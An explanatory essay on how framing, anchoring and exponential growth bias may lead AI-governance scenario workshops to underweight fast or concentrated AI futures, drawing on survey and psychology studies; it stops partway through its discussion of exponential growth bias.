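# Cognitive biases in scenario exercises for AI governance

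## What scenario exercises do and what underweighting means

A scenario exercise is a structured group process in which people build or work through several imagined futures to test their plans. Governments, companies and research institutes run these exercises on subjects where they distrust long-range forecasts, such as energy, climate, defence and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). The exercises usually produce a scenario set, which is a small group of futures, mostly three to five, each told as a short story about how the world came to be a certain way by some later year. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) examined how researchers use the word and found less confusion than the field tends to complain of. In the definition it gives, a scenario is a story about the future that should be possible and plausible and that belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives.

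In July 2026, the UK's Government Office for Science published such a set for AI in 2030, with five futures ranging from slower progress than expected to a take-off (Global Government Forum, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, 2026). One worry about AI scenario sets in general is that they give too little weight to futures in which AI advances very fast or its gains go to one or a few actors. Whether the worry is justified depends partly on how the exercises work and partly on what "too little weight" could mean for a method that usually assigns no probabilities.

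### Why planners use scenarios

Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, traces scenario exercises to Herman Kahn and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US defence research institute, in the 1950s. Kahn wrote out different sequences of events that could end in nuclear war, to persuade the US Air Force that more than one outcome was possible. Around 1970, Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at Royal Dutch Shell brought the idea into business, but their scenarios described alternative end states, regardless of how they came about. Wack regarded statistical forecasts as an opiate and wanted to wean Shell's managers off them.

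The UK Government Office for Science points out in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), its handbook for officials, that most forecasting models extend past trends using a fixed view of how the whole system works, so they become less reliable over long periods as the system changes. Wright and Goodwin add, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, that rare or unprecedented events have no past cases against which to check a probability, so nobody can tell whether to trust a forecaster's "5 per cent". According to *Scenario planning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, companies also adopted scenarios to replace a style of planning in which the whole firm had to believe in, and bet on, one official future.

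### The standard workshop

The dominant school of scenario work is called intuitive logics. Its practitioners reason in groups about cause and effect without considering probability. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, contrast it with two other schools, the French *La Prospective* and "probabilistic modified trends", whose users look for the most probable scenarios. The standard format in intuitive logics is the two-by-two matrix. A group chooses two critical uncertainties (factors it judges both very important and very hard to predict), defines two extreme outcomes for each, and combines these outcomes to get four scenarios.

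In a hypothetical example, a ministry of economic affairs wants to know whether its ten-year plan for AI would work in different futures. It invites a dozen officials and outside experts to a workshop.

1. **List the driving forces.** Participants write down whatever could shape the issue: politics, economics, technology, law, social attitudes, the environment. The ministry's list includes chip supply, energy prices, election results and the spread of freely downloadable AI models.
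2. **Cluster them.** The group draws arrows of cause and effect between these forces and gathers the linked ones under a heading. The heading is neutral about direction. In Wright, Bradfield and Cairns, *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the "Intuitive Logics" method*, the example is "level of growth in inner city housing", which could turn out high or low.
3. **Rank them by impact and uncertainty.** Participants place each cluster on a grid. Important and certain matters call for action now. Important and uncertain ones are the critical uncertainties, the raw material for scenarios.
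4. **Pick two.** They should be independent of each other, so that all four combinations make sense. The ministry picks the speed of AI progress and access to AI.
5. **Define the poles.** For each uncertainty the group names two extreme but still plausible outcomes. The ministry chooses slow and fast for speed, dispersed and concentrated for access. (Some versions of the method put this step before the ranking.)
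6. **Write four stories.** Sub-groups describe life in each quadrant, explain how the world got there and give the story a name, preferably one that does not reveal which future they like.
7. **Test options against them.** Each sub-group imagines that its story is true and marks every policy as robust, redundant or in need of modification. Policies that work in all four futures go ahead, those that work in none go back for revision, and the rest become contingency plans.

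The ministry ends up with this matrix:

| | Access dispersed | Access concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Progress slow** | Many organisations use AI systems that improve a little each year | One or two firms control AI systems that improve a little each year |
| **Progress fast** | Many organisations use AI systems whose abilities change within months | One or two firms control AI systems whose abilities change within months |

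Participants leave out a good deal before they write the four stories. The Government Office for Science suggests that a group bring at least ten critical uncertainties to the choice of axes, so at least eight disappear or survive only as details, unless the group merges several into one broad axis. Wright and Goodwin observe that participants might have written quite different scenarios if they had picked another pair. The grid in the third step can also narrow the stories. If everyone in the ministry's workshop felt sure that AI would progress slowly, they would put speed among the certainties, nobody would make it an axis, and there would be no fast story to test policies against. The last step is also rougher than a table of results makes it look. Wright and colleagues note that planners usually just give each option ticks or crosses under each scenario, without weighing one objective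 against another.

### Forecasts, morphological analysis and tabletop exercises

A forecast commits somebody to an estimate. If an analyst gives a 60 per cent chance that a certain AI system will exist by 2030, later events provide some evidence of how well the analyst judges such things. Nobody can score a scenario this way because its writers do not claim that it will happen.

Morphological analysis starts from the same list of uncertainties but uses more than two. The group lists every combination of outcomes, removes those it judges inconsistent, and develops stories from the most interesting of the rest. If each uncertainty has two possible outcomes, *n* uncertainties give 2ⁿ combinations, so ten give 1,024. In practice, participants compare outcomes in pairs and mark the pairs that could not occur together, which rules out many combinations at once. The method can preserve a future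 that no choice of two axes would have produced, but it takes more work and usually requires an expert facilitator.

In a tabletop exercise, people respond to a scenario as it unfolds. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, distinguishes a basic form, in which the situation stays constant while players work through problems, from an advanced form, in which scripted messages keep changing it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three tabletop exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. At each session, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members during a wave of cyberattacks. In the first turn, criminals were exploiting a fictional AI model that the government had backed. In the second, an equally capable rival model appeared that had few safeguards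 and that anyone could download, and the government lost its leverage over the first developer. Such an exercise tests reactions in far more detail than a matrix can, but participants focus on a single storyline.

### Fast, lopsided and discontinuous futures

The ministry's matrix rightly treats speed and concentration as separate. People often conflate them with each other and with the idea of a sudden break, because the best-known AI stories contain all three.

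A *fast outcome* is a future in which AI capabilities or effects change faster than a government can complete its normal policy response. If a ministry needs three years to draft a law, pass it and staff a regulator, a capability that doubles every six months will double six times in that period, reaching 64 times its starting level. The same growth might not count as fast for an agency that already had the legal powers and could act in a month.

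A *lopsided outcome* is a future in which most of the capability, wealth or power gained from AI falls to one or a few actors. This can happen slowly. One company could buy up its rivals over twenty years, slowly enough for a competition authority to intervene at any point, and still finish with most of the gains. Fast progress can also be widely shared. Capability that doubles every six months might reach everybody at once through freely downloadable models.

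A *discontinuity* is a sudden departure from the previous trend. The sixty-fourfold growth above contains none if the doubling has gone on at that rate for years, because anyone could have predicted it by extending the trend. A discontinuity can also be a slowdown. If a capability that had risen steadily for a decade abruptly stopped improving, with the gains spread widely, that would be a sharp break from trend but neither fast nor lopsided. The ministry's matrix has axes for speed and lopsidedness but none for discontinuity, so all four of its stories could follow smooth trends.

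### Four ways to underweight a future

Underweighting means giving a future less probability, attention or preparation than the evidence and the stakes warrant. It can happen at four points.

Planners can underweight a future by leaving it out of the scenario set. Wright and Goodwin write that a threat an organisation fails to recognise has, "de facto, a zero probability". They cite a study of Scottish textile producers who saw other Scottish firms as their main competitors while the serious challenge came from abroad. A ministry whose workshop never considered concentrated access would, in effect, also be giving it zero probability.

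A scenario set can also include a future, but only in a mild version. Wright and Goodwin give the example of a set in which economic growth ranges from –1 to 4 per cent, and ask how anyone could be sure that this covers the possibilities. The ministry might define its "fast" pole as AI that raises productivity growth by half a percentage point. The matrix would still have a box labelled "fast", but the policies in that box would face no serious test.

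A scenario set can also present a future without toning it down, and readers may still dismiss it as too unlikely. Suppose the evidence supports a 10 per cent chance of the fast, concentrated future, but the officials who read the story privately put it at 1 per cent. The error is then in the officials' judgement, not in the scenario set.

Finally, people can judge the probability correctly and still prepare too little. Suppose the fast, concentrated future has a 10 per cent chance and would cost the country €50 billion, and spending €1 billion now would halve that loss. The expected saving is then 0.10 × €25 billion, or €2.5 billion. A ministry that accepts these figures and spends nothing has underweighted the future. Wright and Goodwin draw on Bazerman and Watkins, who call such cases "predictable surprises". Decision makers have the information but do not act on it, because the cost is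 immediate, the benefit is vague, and nobody gets credit for a disaster that did not occur. As an example, Wright and Goodwin ask whether airlines would have paid for armoured cockpit doors before September 2001.

Anyone who reads a published scenario set can spot two of these faults, the omission of a possibility and its inclusion only in a mild version. Misjudged probabilities can be detected only by asking participants for numerical estimates, and inadequate preparation only by examining budgets, laws and staffing.

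### The objection that scenarios carry no probabilities

Many scenario practitioners would reject all this as a category mistake. In the tradition of Kahn and Wack, scenarios describe what is possible, not what is likely. Millett sets out the argument that numbers imply a precision nobody has, distract from the story and can lead managers to plan only for the "most likely" future. According to this argument, planners should treat all the scenarios as equally likely and prepare for each. Nobody can then give a scenario too low a probability, because scenarios are not assigned probabilities at all.

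The objection is right that nobody should score a scenario set as a forecast, and that a missing future does not prove the authors thought it impossible. Any detailed story is also extremely unlikely to come true in every detail, so a charge of underweighting makes sense only for the broad class of futures the story represents, such as all those in which AI outpaces legislation.

But scenario exercises weight futures even when nobody writes the weights down, first by selecting which scenarios to include. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* assigned no probabilities to its scenarios and offered no preference among them, yet it excluded outlying "surprise" or "disaster" scenarios. According to *Scenario planning*, some guidelines call for scenarios of roughly equal probability, or at least none that differ by a factor of ten. That rule would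 exclude a future with a 3 per cent chance, even if the stakes were enormous.

Asking for "plausible" scenarios may also filter out extreme ones. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulated exercise on either the coronavirus pandemic or the UK housing market. Participants gave extreme low and high values for outcomes such as the number of deaths. One group was asked for values that were extreme yet still "probable", another for "plausible" values and a third for "surprising" ones. The first two groups' values did not differ significantly, and a follow-up showed that participants understood the two words in much the same way. Only "surprising" drew more extreme values. Because the participants were individuals choosing numbers, the experiment is weaker evidence about how facilitated groups work with stories.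 Still, it is evidence against the idea that a workshop can avoid judgements of likelihood by asking for plausibility.

People also weight scenarios by how much attention they give each one. Millett, who had worked on more than a hundred scenario projects, reports that teams and executives do not treat scenarios equally. They drift towards the ones they find most interesting, which tend to reflect corporate culture and wishful thinking. A ministry also has to weight scenarios when it sets a budget, because money spent on one contingency cannot be spent on another, and even an equal split is a choice of weights. Van Vuuren and Riahi describe both sides of the same dispute among climate modellers, including the view that somebody always judges likelihood in the end, and that the only question is who does it and when.

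This reply establishes that a scenario exercise can underweight a future, but not that any particular omission is a mistake. The ministry may leave out a future because another department already covers it, or because it would call for exactly the same policies as a future in the set.

### The charge as an argument

Put as an argument, the case against AI scenario exercises has four premises.

1. Known biases of judgement act on the people who take part in these exercises.
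2. On balance, the biases push against fast and lopsided futures.
3. Real exercises show the gaps that such a push would produce.
4. The neglected futures deserved more weight, given the evidence and the stakes.

If all four premises hold, there is good reason to think that the exercises systematically underweight fast and lopsided outcomes. Each premise can fail without the others. The first fails if a bias that psychologists found in individuals answering questionnaires disappears when experts argue face to face for a day. The second could fail because some biases make unusual outcomes seem more likely. People who imagine a chain of events in detail tend to overestimate its likelihood, an effect known as the simulation heuristic, so a gripping story about runaway AI may seem more likely than it should. The third fails if organisers know about these problems and correct for them, so that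 the published sets of scenarios give fast and lopsided futures their full weight. The fourth fails if such futures really were very unlikely, or if preparing for them would have achieved nothing, because it was then reasonable to leave them out.

If only the third and fourth premises hold, AI exercises do neglect futures that deserved more attention, but for some reason other than bias. Perhaps the minister who commissioned the work ruled those futures out of scope. Training participants to avoid bias would not help in that case. Even if all four premises hold, the biases might not have caused the gaps, since participants can be biased against the same futures that an exercise neglects for another reason.

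Hindsight is a particular risk when assessing the fourth premise, which depends on the evidence that planners had, or could easily have had, when they built the set of scenarios. They may have had good reason to consider a future unlikely even if it later came true, or to give a chapter and funding to one that never did.

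## Framing: how the question limits the futures considered

Somebody writes the question on the invitation to the ministry's workshop before participants list any driving forces. It might be "How capable will AI be in ten years?" or "How will AI change jobs over the next ten years?", and a group could easily build different scenarios from each. Framing is the effect of a question's wording or boundaries on people's answers. The term therefore covers two separate effects, and it is easy to cite evidence about one as though it supported the other.

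### Wording and frames of reference

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes the classic demonstration of a wording effect. University students chose between two programmes to combat a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose A. Another group of 155 read the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die, while programme D had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78 per cent chose D.

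A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. Saving 200 people out of 600 means letting 400 die, and the expected number saved is 200 in every case (⅓ × 600 for the gambles). Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal in preferences by saying that people tend to avoid risks when choosing between gains and take them when choosing between losses. They saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

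Something similar could happen when the ministry tests its policies. Participants might tick a retraining scheme that "keeps 200,000 of the 600,000 threatened jobs" but put a cross against the same scheme if it is described as one that "loses 400,000". That would distort the choice of policy, but it would not remove any future from the scenario set.

A frame of reference can keep a possible future from being considered at all. It is a person's idea of what the problem is about, including who the rivals are, what might change and which questions are worth asking. Tversky and Kahneman's definition of a "decision frame" is broad enough to include this, since they say that the frame depends partly on the decision maker's norms and habits. But in their disease problem everybody sees both programmes and all their outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show how often planners fail to think of a possibility.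 Likewise, managers who overlook a foreign competitor might still choose consistently between two descriptions of the same option. An organiser can deal with wording by stating each option both ways, but that will not bring in a competitor nobody in the room has thought of.

### What managers overlook

Most of the evidence about frames of reference comes from field studies. Besides the Scottish textile producers who watched only each other, Wright and Goodwin describe Gerry Johnson's long case study of a British clothing retailer. Its managers, who had been successful, played down information that clashed with their strategy and kept making small adjustments while the market moved further away from them. Pierre Wack of Shell thought that large, well-run companies were especially prone to this.

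Expertise does not seem to help much. Wright and Goodwin also cite Philip Tetlock's study, in which some 280 experts made about 28,000 predictions of political and economic developments in about 60 countries. The experts usually did no better than simple statistical models. When they were wrong, they tended to say that the event had almost happened or that only their timing was off, and they changed their views less readily than non-experts did.

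Participants can carry the same habits into a scenario workshop. O'Brien, whom Wright and Goodwin cite, found that participants regularly picked economic factors such as exchange rates and interest rates as their uncertainties, and then featured them prominently in their scenarios.

This is good evidence that narrow frames exist and that people cling to them, but poor evidence of how common they are, because a case study of a struggling firm leaves out firms that had equally narrow frames and did well. Tetlock's study is far larger, but it measured the accuracy of experts' forecasts, not the range of futures they considered.

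### Experiments on scenario planning and framing

Some researchers think that scenario planning cures framing. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested this on 252 graduate management students, comparing it with traditional strategic planning tools. Scenario planning reduced the students' framing bias and improved the quality of their decisions more than the traditional tools did. But the students rated that quality themselves, and people who have just worked through several futures may feel that they decided well whether or not they did. The reduction in framing bias is more useful evidence, but the study used the term as behavioural decision theory does, for how people respond to a problem that the experimenter has already set. The study doesn't show whether scenario planning brings in futures that a group would otherwise have missed.

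*Overcoming strategic persistence* comes closer to that question. It reports a multi-round laboratory game in which players had to abandon their strategy to succeed. Analysing multiple scenarios helped them switch, mainly by strengthening their belief in a new strategy, but how much the analysis helped depended on their earlier performance.

In the doctoral thesis *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases* (University of Strathclyde), Crawford (2021) concludes that even the smallest change in information can bias several of the kinds of thinking that an intuitive-logics workshop requires. Crawford wrote high-threat and low-threat versions of short descriptions of organisations, including a local zoo and a confectionery company. Volunteers read these and then came up with ideas, linked causes to effects, and judged impact and predictability. Crawford lists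 the lack of control conditions as a limitation. Without volunteers who read a neutral version, a difference between the groups could mean that the high-threat version raised concern or that the low-threat version lowered it.

Both results can be true because Meissner and Wulf studied how scenario planning affects decisions, whereas Crawford studied how background information affects scenario thinking. A gloomy or soothing briefing paper might tilt the four scenarios the ministry's officials build, and the officials might still leave the workshop less easily swayed by the wording of a policy option.

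### Wording effects in surveys of AI researchers

The clearest AI case is an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024). Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116.

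Taken literally, these answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do nearly every occupation. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes an even odder pair of answers from the same survey. The median estimate was a 25 per cent chance of machines doing every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5 per cent chance of their doing an AI researcher's job by 2033.

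The format of the question also mattered. Some respondents received fixed probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and supplied the years. Others received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities.

| What machines can do | Format | Years from 2023 to a 50 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | Fixed probabilities | 17 |
| Every task | Fixed years | 34 |
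| Every task | Both combined | 24 |
| Every occupation | Both combined | 93 |

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) puts the effect of framing within a single definition at 10 to 15 years. For the question about tasks, the effect was 17 years. This is close to a pure wording effect, because the event was the same and respondents were randomly assigned to a question format.

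The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is harder to interpret, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know its cause. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers individually, then name a job that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have pictured employers adopting the machines, despite the instruction. If so, the word "occupation" changed which event they were forecasting, and the gap reflects their frames of reference as much as the wording.

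In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) add a rough check. They asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it, then extrapolated from that rate. The median projection was 19 years. It covers single areas of AI, not all human work, but it is much closer to the answer about tasks than to the answer about occupations.

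The format of a question can even make forecasters appear to change their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares the answers of 49 researchers surveyed in both 2016 and 2019. Their forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task seemed to move from 2062 to 2076. The change was statistically significant when respondents gave probabilities for fixed years (p = 0.03), but not when they gave years for fixed probabilities (p = 0.86).

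Other changes of wording make little difference. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about when AI would have subjective experiences, and found no significant difference between the same two formats (p = 0.88). Grace and colleagues also tried three wordings of a question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, and the medians were 5, 10 and 5 per cent. However, the median was 10 per cent for such an outcome through loss of control over AI and 5 per cent for one through AI advances of any kind, which should be at least as likely.

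Framing can change the public's estimates far more. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. An employee of the institute that ran the study, commenting under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected experts to be less susceptible because most had already formed views. That is plausible, but the 17-year gap shows that framing affects AI researchers too.

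### Newer surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median forecast for the year was 2050.

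This 2050 date is not comparable with the earlier survey's 2047, because the newer question leaves out physical work and its date applies only if AGI arrives this century. If we treat the panel's medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.8), some time between 2050 and 2065.

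The same panel's first report presented answers to one question as answers to another. The institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute then reported the average answer for "rapid", 23 per cent, as the chance of rapid progress. Someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. According to an update quoted under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording.

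Open questions also produce different results. Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers which one thing most worried them about AI, and 3 per cent named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). Yet in the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A researcher can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about disinformation. Scenario workshops also start with an open question, when participants list driving forces. If few of them mention very fast progress, that doesn't mean they think it unlikely.

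### Asking about jobs, adoption or regulation

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people often treat as one: an AI system with a certain capability exists, organisations use it widely, and society changes measurably as a result. Productivity gains from electricity in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software can spread much faster, as when ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

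If the ministry asks only about jobs, futures with slow and rapid AI progress may look similar. According to a forecast in InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, economists expected 59.2 per cent of Americans to be in the labour force in 2050 if AI progress was slow and 55.0 per cent if it was rapid, compared with 62.6 per cent in 2025. The range for rapid progress was wide, from 45.5 to 61.0 per cent, but the central estimates for two very different technological futures are only 4.2 percentage points apart. A labour ministry might reasonably plan around that difference, but a cybersecurity agency that used the same scenarios could miss a dangerous capability that arrived years before it affected employment.

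A question about adoption focuses participants on how many organisations use AI rather than who owns it. If every firm in a country used AI but one supplier collected most of the profit, a group that measured only use might wrongly record the benefits as widely shared. The question "How should we regulate AI over the next decade?" encourages participants to assume that regulators will have time to act, which they will not if AI advances quickly. Participants can make the same assumption when a scenario matrix has no axis for speed, as in one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

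Definitions can affect policy advice as well as forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite wargames from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied greatly depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

### Which way framing pushes

A question's wording can shift forecasts in either direction. AI researchers gave later dates when asked for the probability of an outcome by fixed years than when asked for the years matching fixed probabilities, and later dates still when asked about occupations. But an organiser can also push people towards alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made that complaint about the survey by Grace and colleagues. Wording effects alone do not show that AI exercises neglect fast futures, so one has to look at the questions the organisers wrote.

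Frames of reference are less neutral because they come from experience. Wright and Goodwin say planners' frames are often too narrow or too rooted in the past. Officials used to technologies that took decades to spread will probably favour scenarios of gradual change. For the same reason, staff at an AI company who have seen rapid progress for years could find it hard to take a slowdown seriously. The direction of the bias therefore depends on who sets the question and who takes part. The ministry could check it by asking half its participants about capability and the other half about jobs, then comparing their lists of driving forces.

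## Anchoring: how starting points limit estimates

Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to stay too close to a starting value. Suppose the ministry's briefing paper mentions that the best AI systems can do software tasks that take a person about twelve hours, and the facilitator later asks how long a task they will be able to do in a year. Most people will start from twelve hours and adjust. Unlike framing, which depends on the wording and boundaries of a question, anchoring can occur when two groups answer the same question with different numbers in mind.

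### The experiments

In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman described a demonstration with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65.

Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman later compared anchored and unanchored estimates from 156 students at Berkeley. Students who estimated the length of the Mississippi without an anchor gave a median of 800 miles. The median was 300 miles among those first asked whether the river was longer or shorter than 70 miles, and 1,500 among those asked about 2,000 miles. The river is about 2,300 miles long, so the high anchor made the estimates more accurate.

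Anchoring has replicated better than most effects in psychology. For *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated four of these estimation problems with more than 5,000 people each, across 36 samples. They stated the anchor as a fact. For example, they told some people that Chicago had more than 200,000 inhabitants and others that it had fewer than 5 million.

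| Quantity | Mean estimate after low anchor | Mean estimate after high anchor | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 3,200 (told "more than 100") | 26,700 (told "fewer than 50,000") | 2.42 |
| Height of Mount Everest, feet | 11,800 (more than 2,000) | 34,500 (less than 45,500) | 2.23 |
| Population of Chicago | 1.03 million (more than 200,000) | 3.00 million (fewer than 5 million) | 1.79 |
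| San Francisco to New York, miles | 2,850 (more than 1,500) | 3,990 (less than 6,000) | 1.17 |

The effect size *d* is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the answers. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large. All 36 samples showed a statistically significant effect on all four questions. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, reports an average of 0.825 on a similar scale. The average remains large after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

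Some of this may not be error. Someone who hears that Chicago has fewer than 5 million people can reasonably infer that it is not a small town. The same meta-analysis found weaker effects, or none, when people happened to see a number but didn't have to compare anything with it. Two experiments on prices, in which participants watched dice determine the anchor, also found no effect, though the wheel-of-fortune experiment suggests that an apparently random number can sometimes influence estimates. Most numbers in an AI workshop are relevant, and participants ought to use them without giving them too much weight. Overweighting is difficult to detect from any single estimate.

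Professional experience does not remove the effect either. In a 1987 study, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents inspect a real house and value it. Agents given a higher asking price gave higher valuations, though few mentioned the asking price as a reason. According to a research summary from Palo Alto University, a meta-analysis also found anchoring in legal decisions, such as damages and prison terms.

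### Why estimates stay close, and what that means for experts

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor, move towards more plausible values and stop too soon, perhaps at the near edge of the range they find believable. Suppose an expert thinks AI systems will manage tasks of between 30 and 200 hours next year. The expert would stop at around 30 hours if they started from 12, and at around 200 if they started from 1,000.

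On this account, more time for thought should help, and so should expertise when it narrows the believable range. But averaging the answers of a dozen experts who all started from 12 hours would not remove the error, because they would all have stopped on the same side of the correct answer.

The main rival explanation is selective recall. Considering an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, and people then base their estimate on those facts. A low figure might remind the ministry's experts of failed pilot projects and unreliable software, whereas a high one might remind them of the latest mathematical proofs. Expertise would then offer little protection, since experts know more facts of both kinds. Discussion could make the bias worse. If four people each mention a different failed pilot, the group may treat these as four independent reasons for caution, even though the same number prompted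 them all.

Recent evidence counts against the first account. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) followed a plan fixed in advance and found no evidence that people adjust away from an anchor in one direction. That doesn't establish selective recall, and Weber and Röseler (2025) think the mechanisms are not yet fully clear. An organiser therefore can't assume that a longer discussion will fix the problem. Choosing participants who resist anchors isn't promising either. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and concluded that researchers can't yet reliably measure who is susceptible.

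### Anchors in a scenario exercise

The most obvious anchor is what AI systems can do on the day of the workshop. Participants have used these systems and remember what went wrong. If AI keeps improving, this anchor is always below the right answer, and the gap grows with the number of years the exercise covers. Organisers can build some improvement into the scale, as in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), where even the lowest capability score means systems substantially better than today's.

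People who follow AI closely are more likely to start from the recent trend. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives an unusually clear record of doing so in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take a human expert. In January 2026, the best system it had measured could do five-hour tasks about half the time. According to Cotra, the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. There were signs that progress had sped up, so Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In February, a new model scored about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

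Anchoring would lead a forecaster to predict a small step up from the trend and later make a large revision. A sensible forecaster might do the same if the early data were ambiguous and the later data were better, so one person's forecasts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The wording of an axis's end points can act as an anchor even if it contains no number. Klein and colleagues also replicated an experiment in which people reported how much television they watched per day. One group's scale had only one option above two and a half hours, while the other group's had only one below it. People who saw the first scale were less likely to report watching more than two and a half hours (*d* = 0.49), apparently because they took the middle of the scale to be normal. If the ministry defines "fast" as AI that can do a day's work unaided, participants may similarly treat a day's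 work as the most a serious person would consider, and not bring up a month's work.

Earlier scenarios are anchors too. For its 2026 set, the Government Office for Science reused its 2023 method and, after a review, broadly kept the same critical uncertainties, although it rewrote the evidence and the stories. Continuity has benefits, such as letting departments compare their old tests with new ones. But it also makes adding a new possibility harder than keeping an old one, because the new one has to replace something already on the list and the old one only has to pass the review.

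Finally, participants may arrive with a well-known date in mind, such as 2047, from the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, or 2027, from the title of the scenario *AI 2027*. Sarma and colleagues offer several more, noting that prediction markets and models based on computing power give central estimates in the 2030s, while some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. They also advise planners to guard against anchoring on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures". This use of the word is broader than the psychologists', because a comfortable storyline need not contain a number.

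### Anchors that pull estimates up

Anchoring can make estimates more or less cautious, depending on the starting point. People who were told that Everest was lower than 45,500 feet estimated 34,500 feet on average, well above the true height of about 29,000. Similarly, if the ministry's officials would otherwise have expected AGI in 2045, a briefing that opens with an alarming forecast of 2027 may draw their estimates towards the 2030s, and one that opens with 2060 may push their estimates later.

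This can happen even if the officials don't believe the forecast. Probably almost no one thought the Mississippi was close to 70 miles long, yet that figure still cut the median estimate by more than half. The Mississippi example also shows that an anchor that raises estimates may improve them. A dramatic published date can make a workshop's estimates more or less accurate, depending on what the participants would have estimated without it.

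The direction of the bias therefore depends on which anchor people use. Published dates can pull estimates earlier or later because they fall on both sides of most people's expectations. Extrapolating a trend can overshoot if progress slows or undershoot if it speeds up. Only the first anchor, today's systems, consistently pulls estimates of future capabilities downward as long as AI keeps improving. It is probably the strongest anchor for officials who do not follow forecasts.

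### Exponential growth bias

People also tend to underestimate quantities that grow by repeated multiplication, even when nobody has given them a misleading number. This is called exponential growth bias. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments shows how it differs from anchoring. They gave students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median answer of 2,250. The other saw the same numbers in ascending order, starting with 1 × 2 × 3, and gave a median of 512. Anchoring explains the gap between the groups, because they started from different partial results. But both groups fell far short of the correct answer, 40,320.

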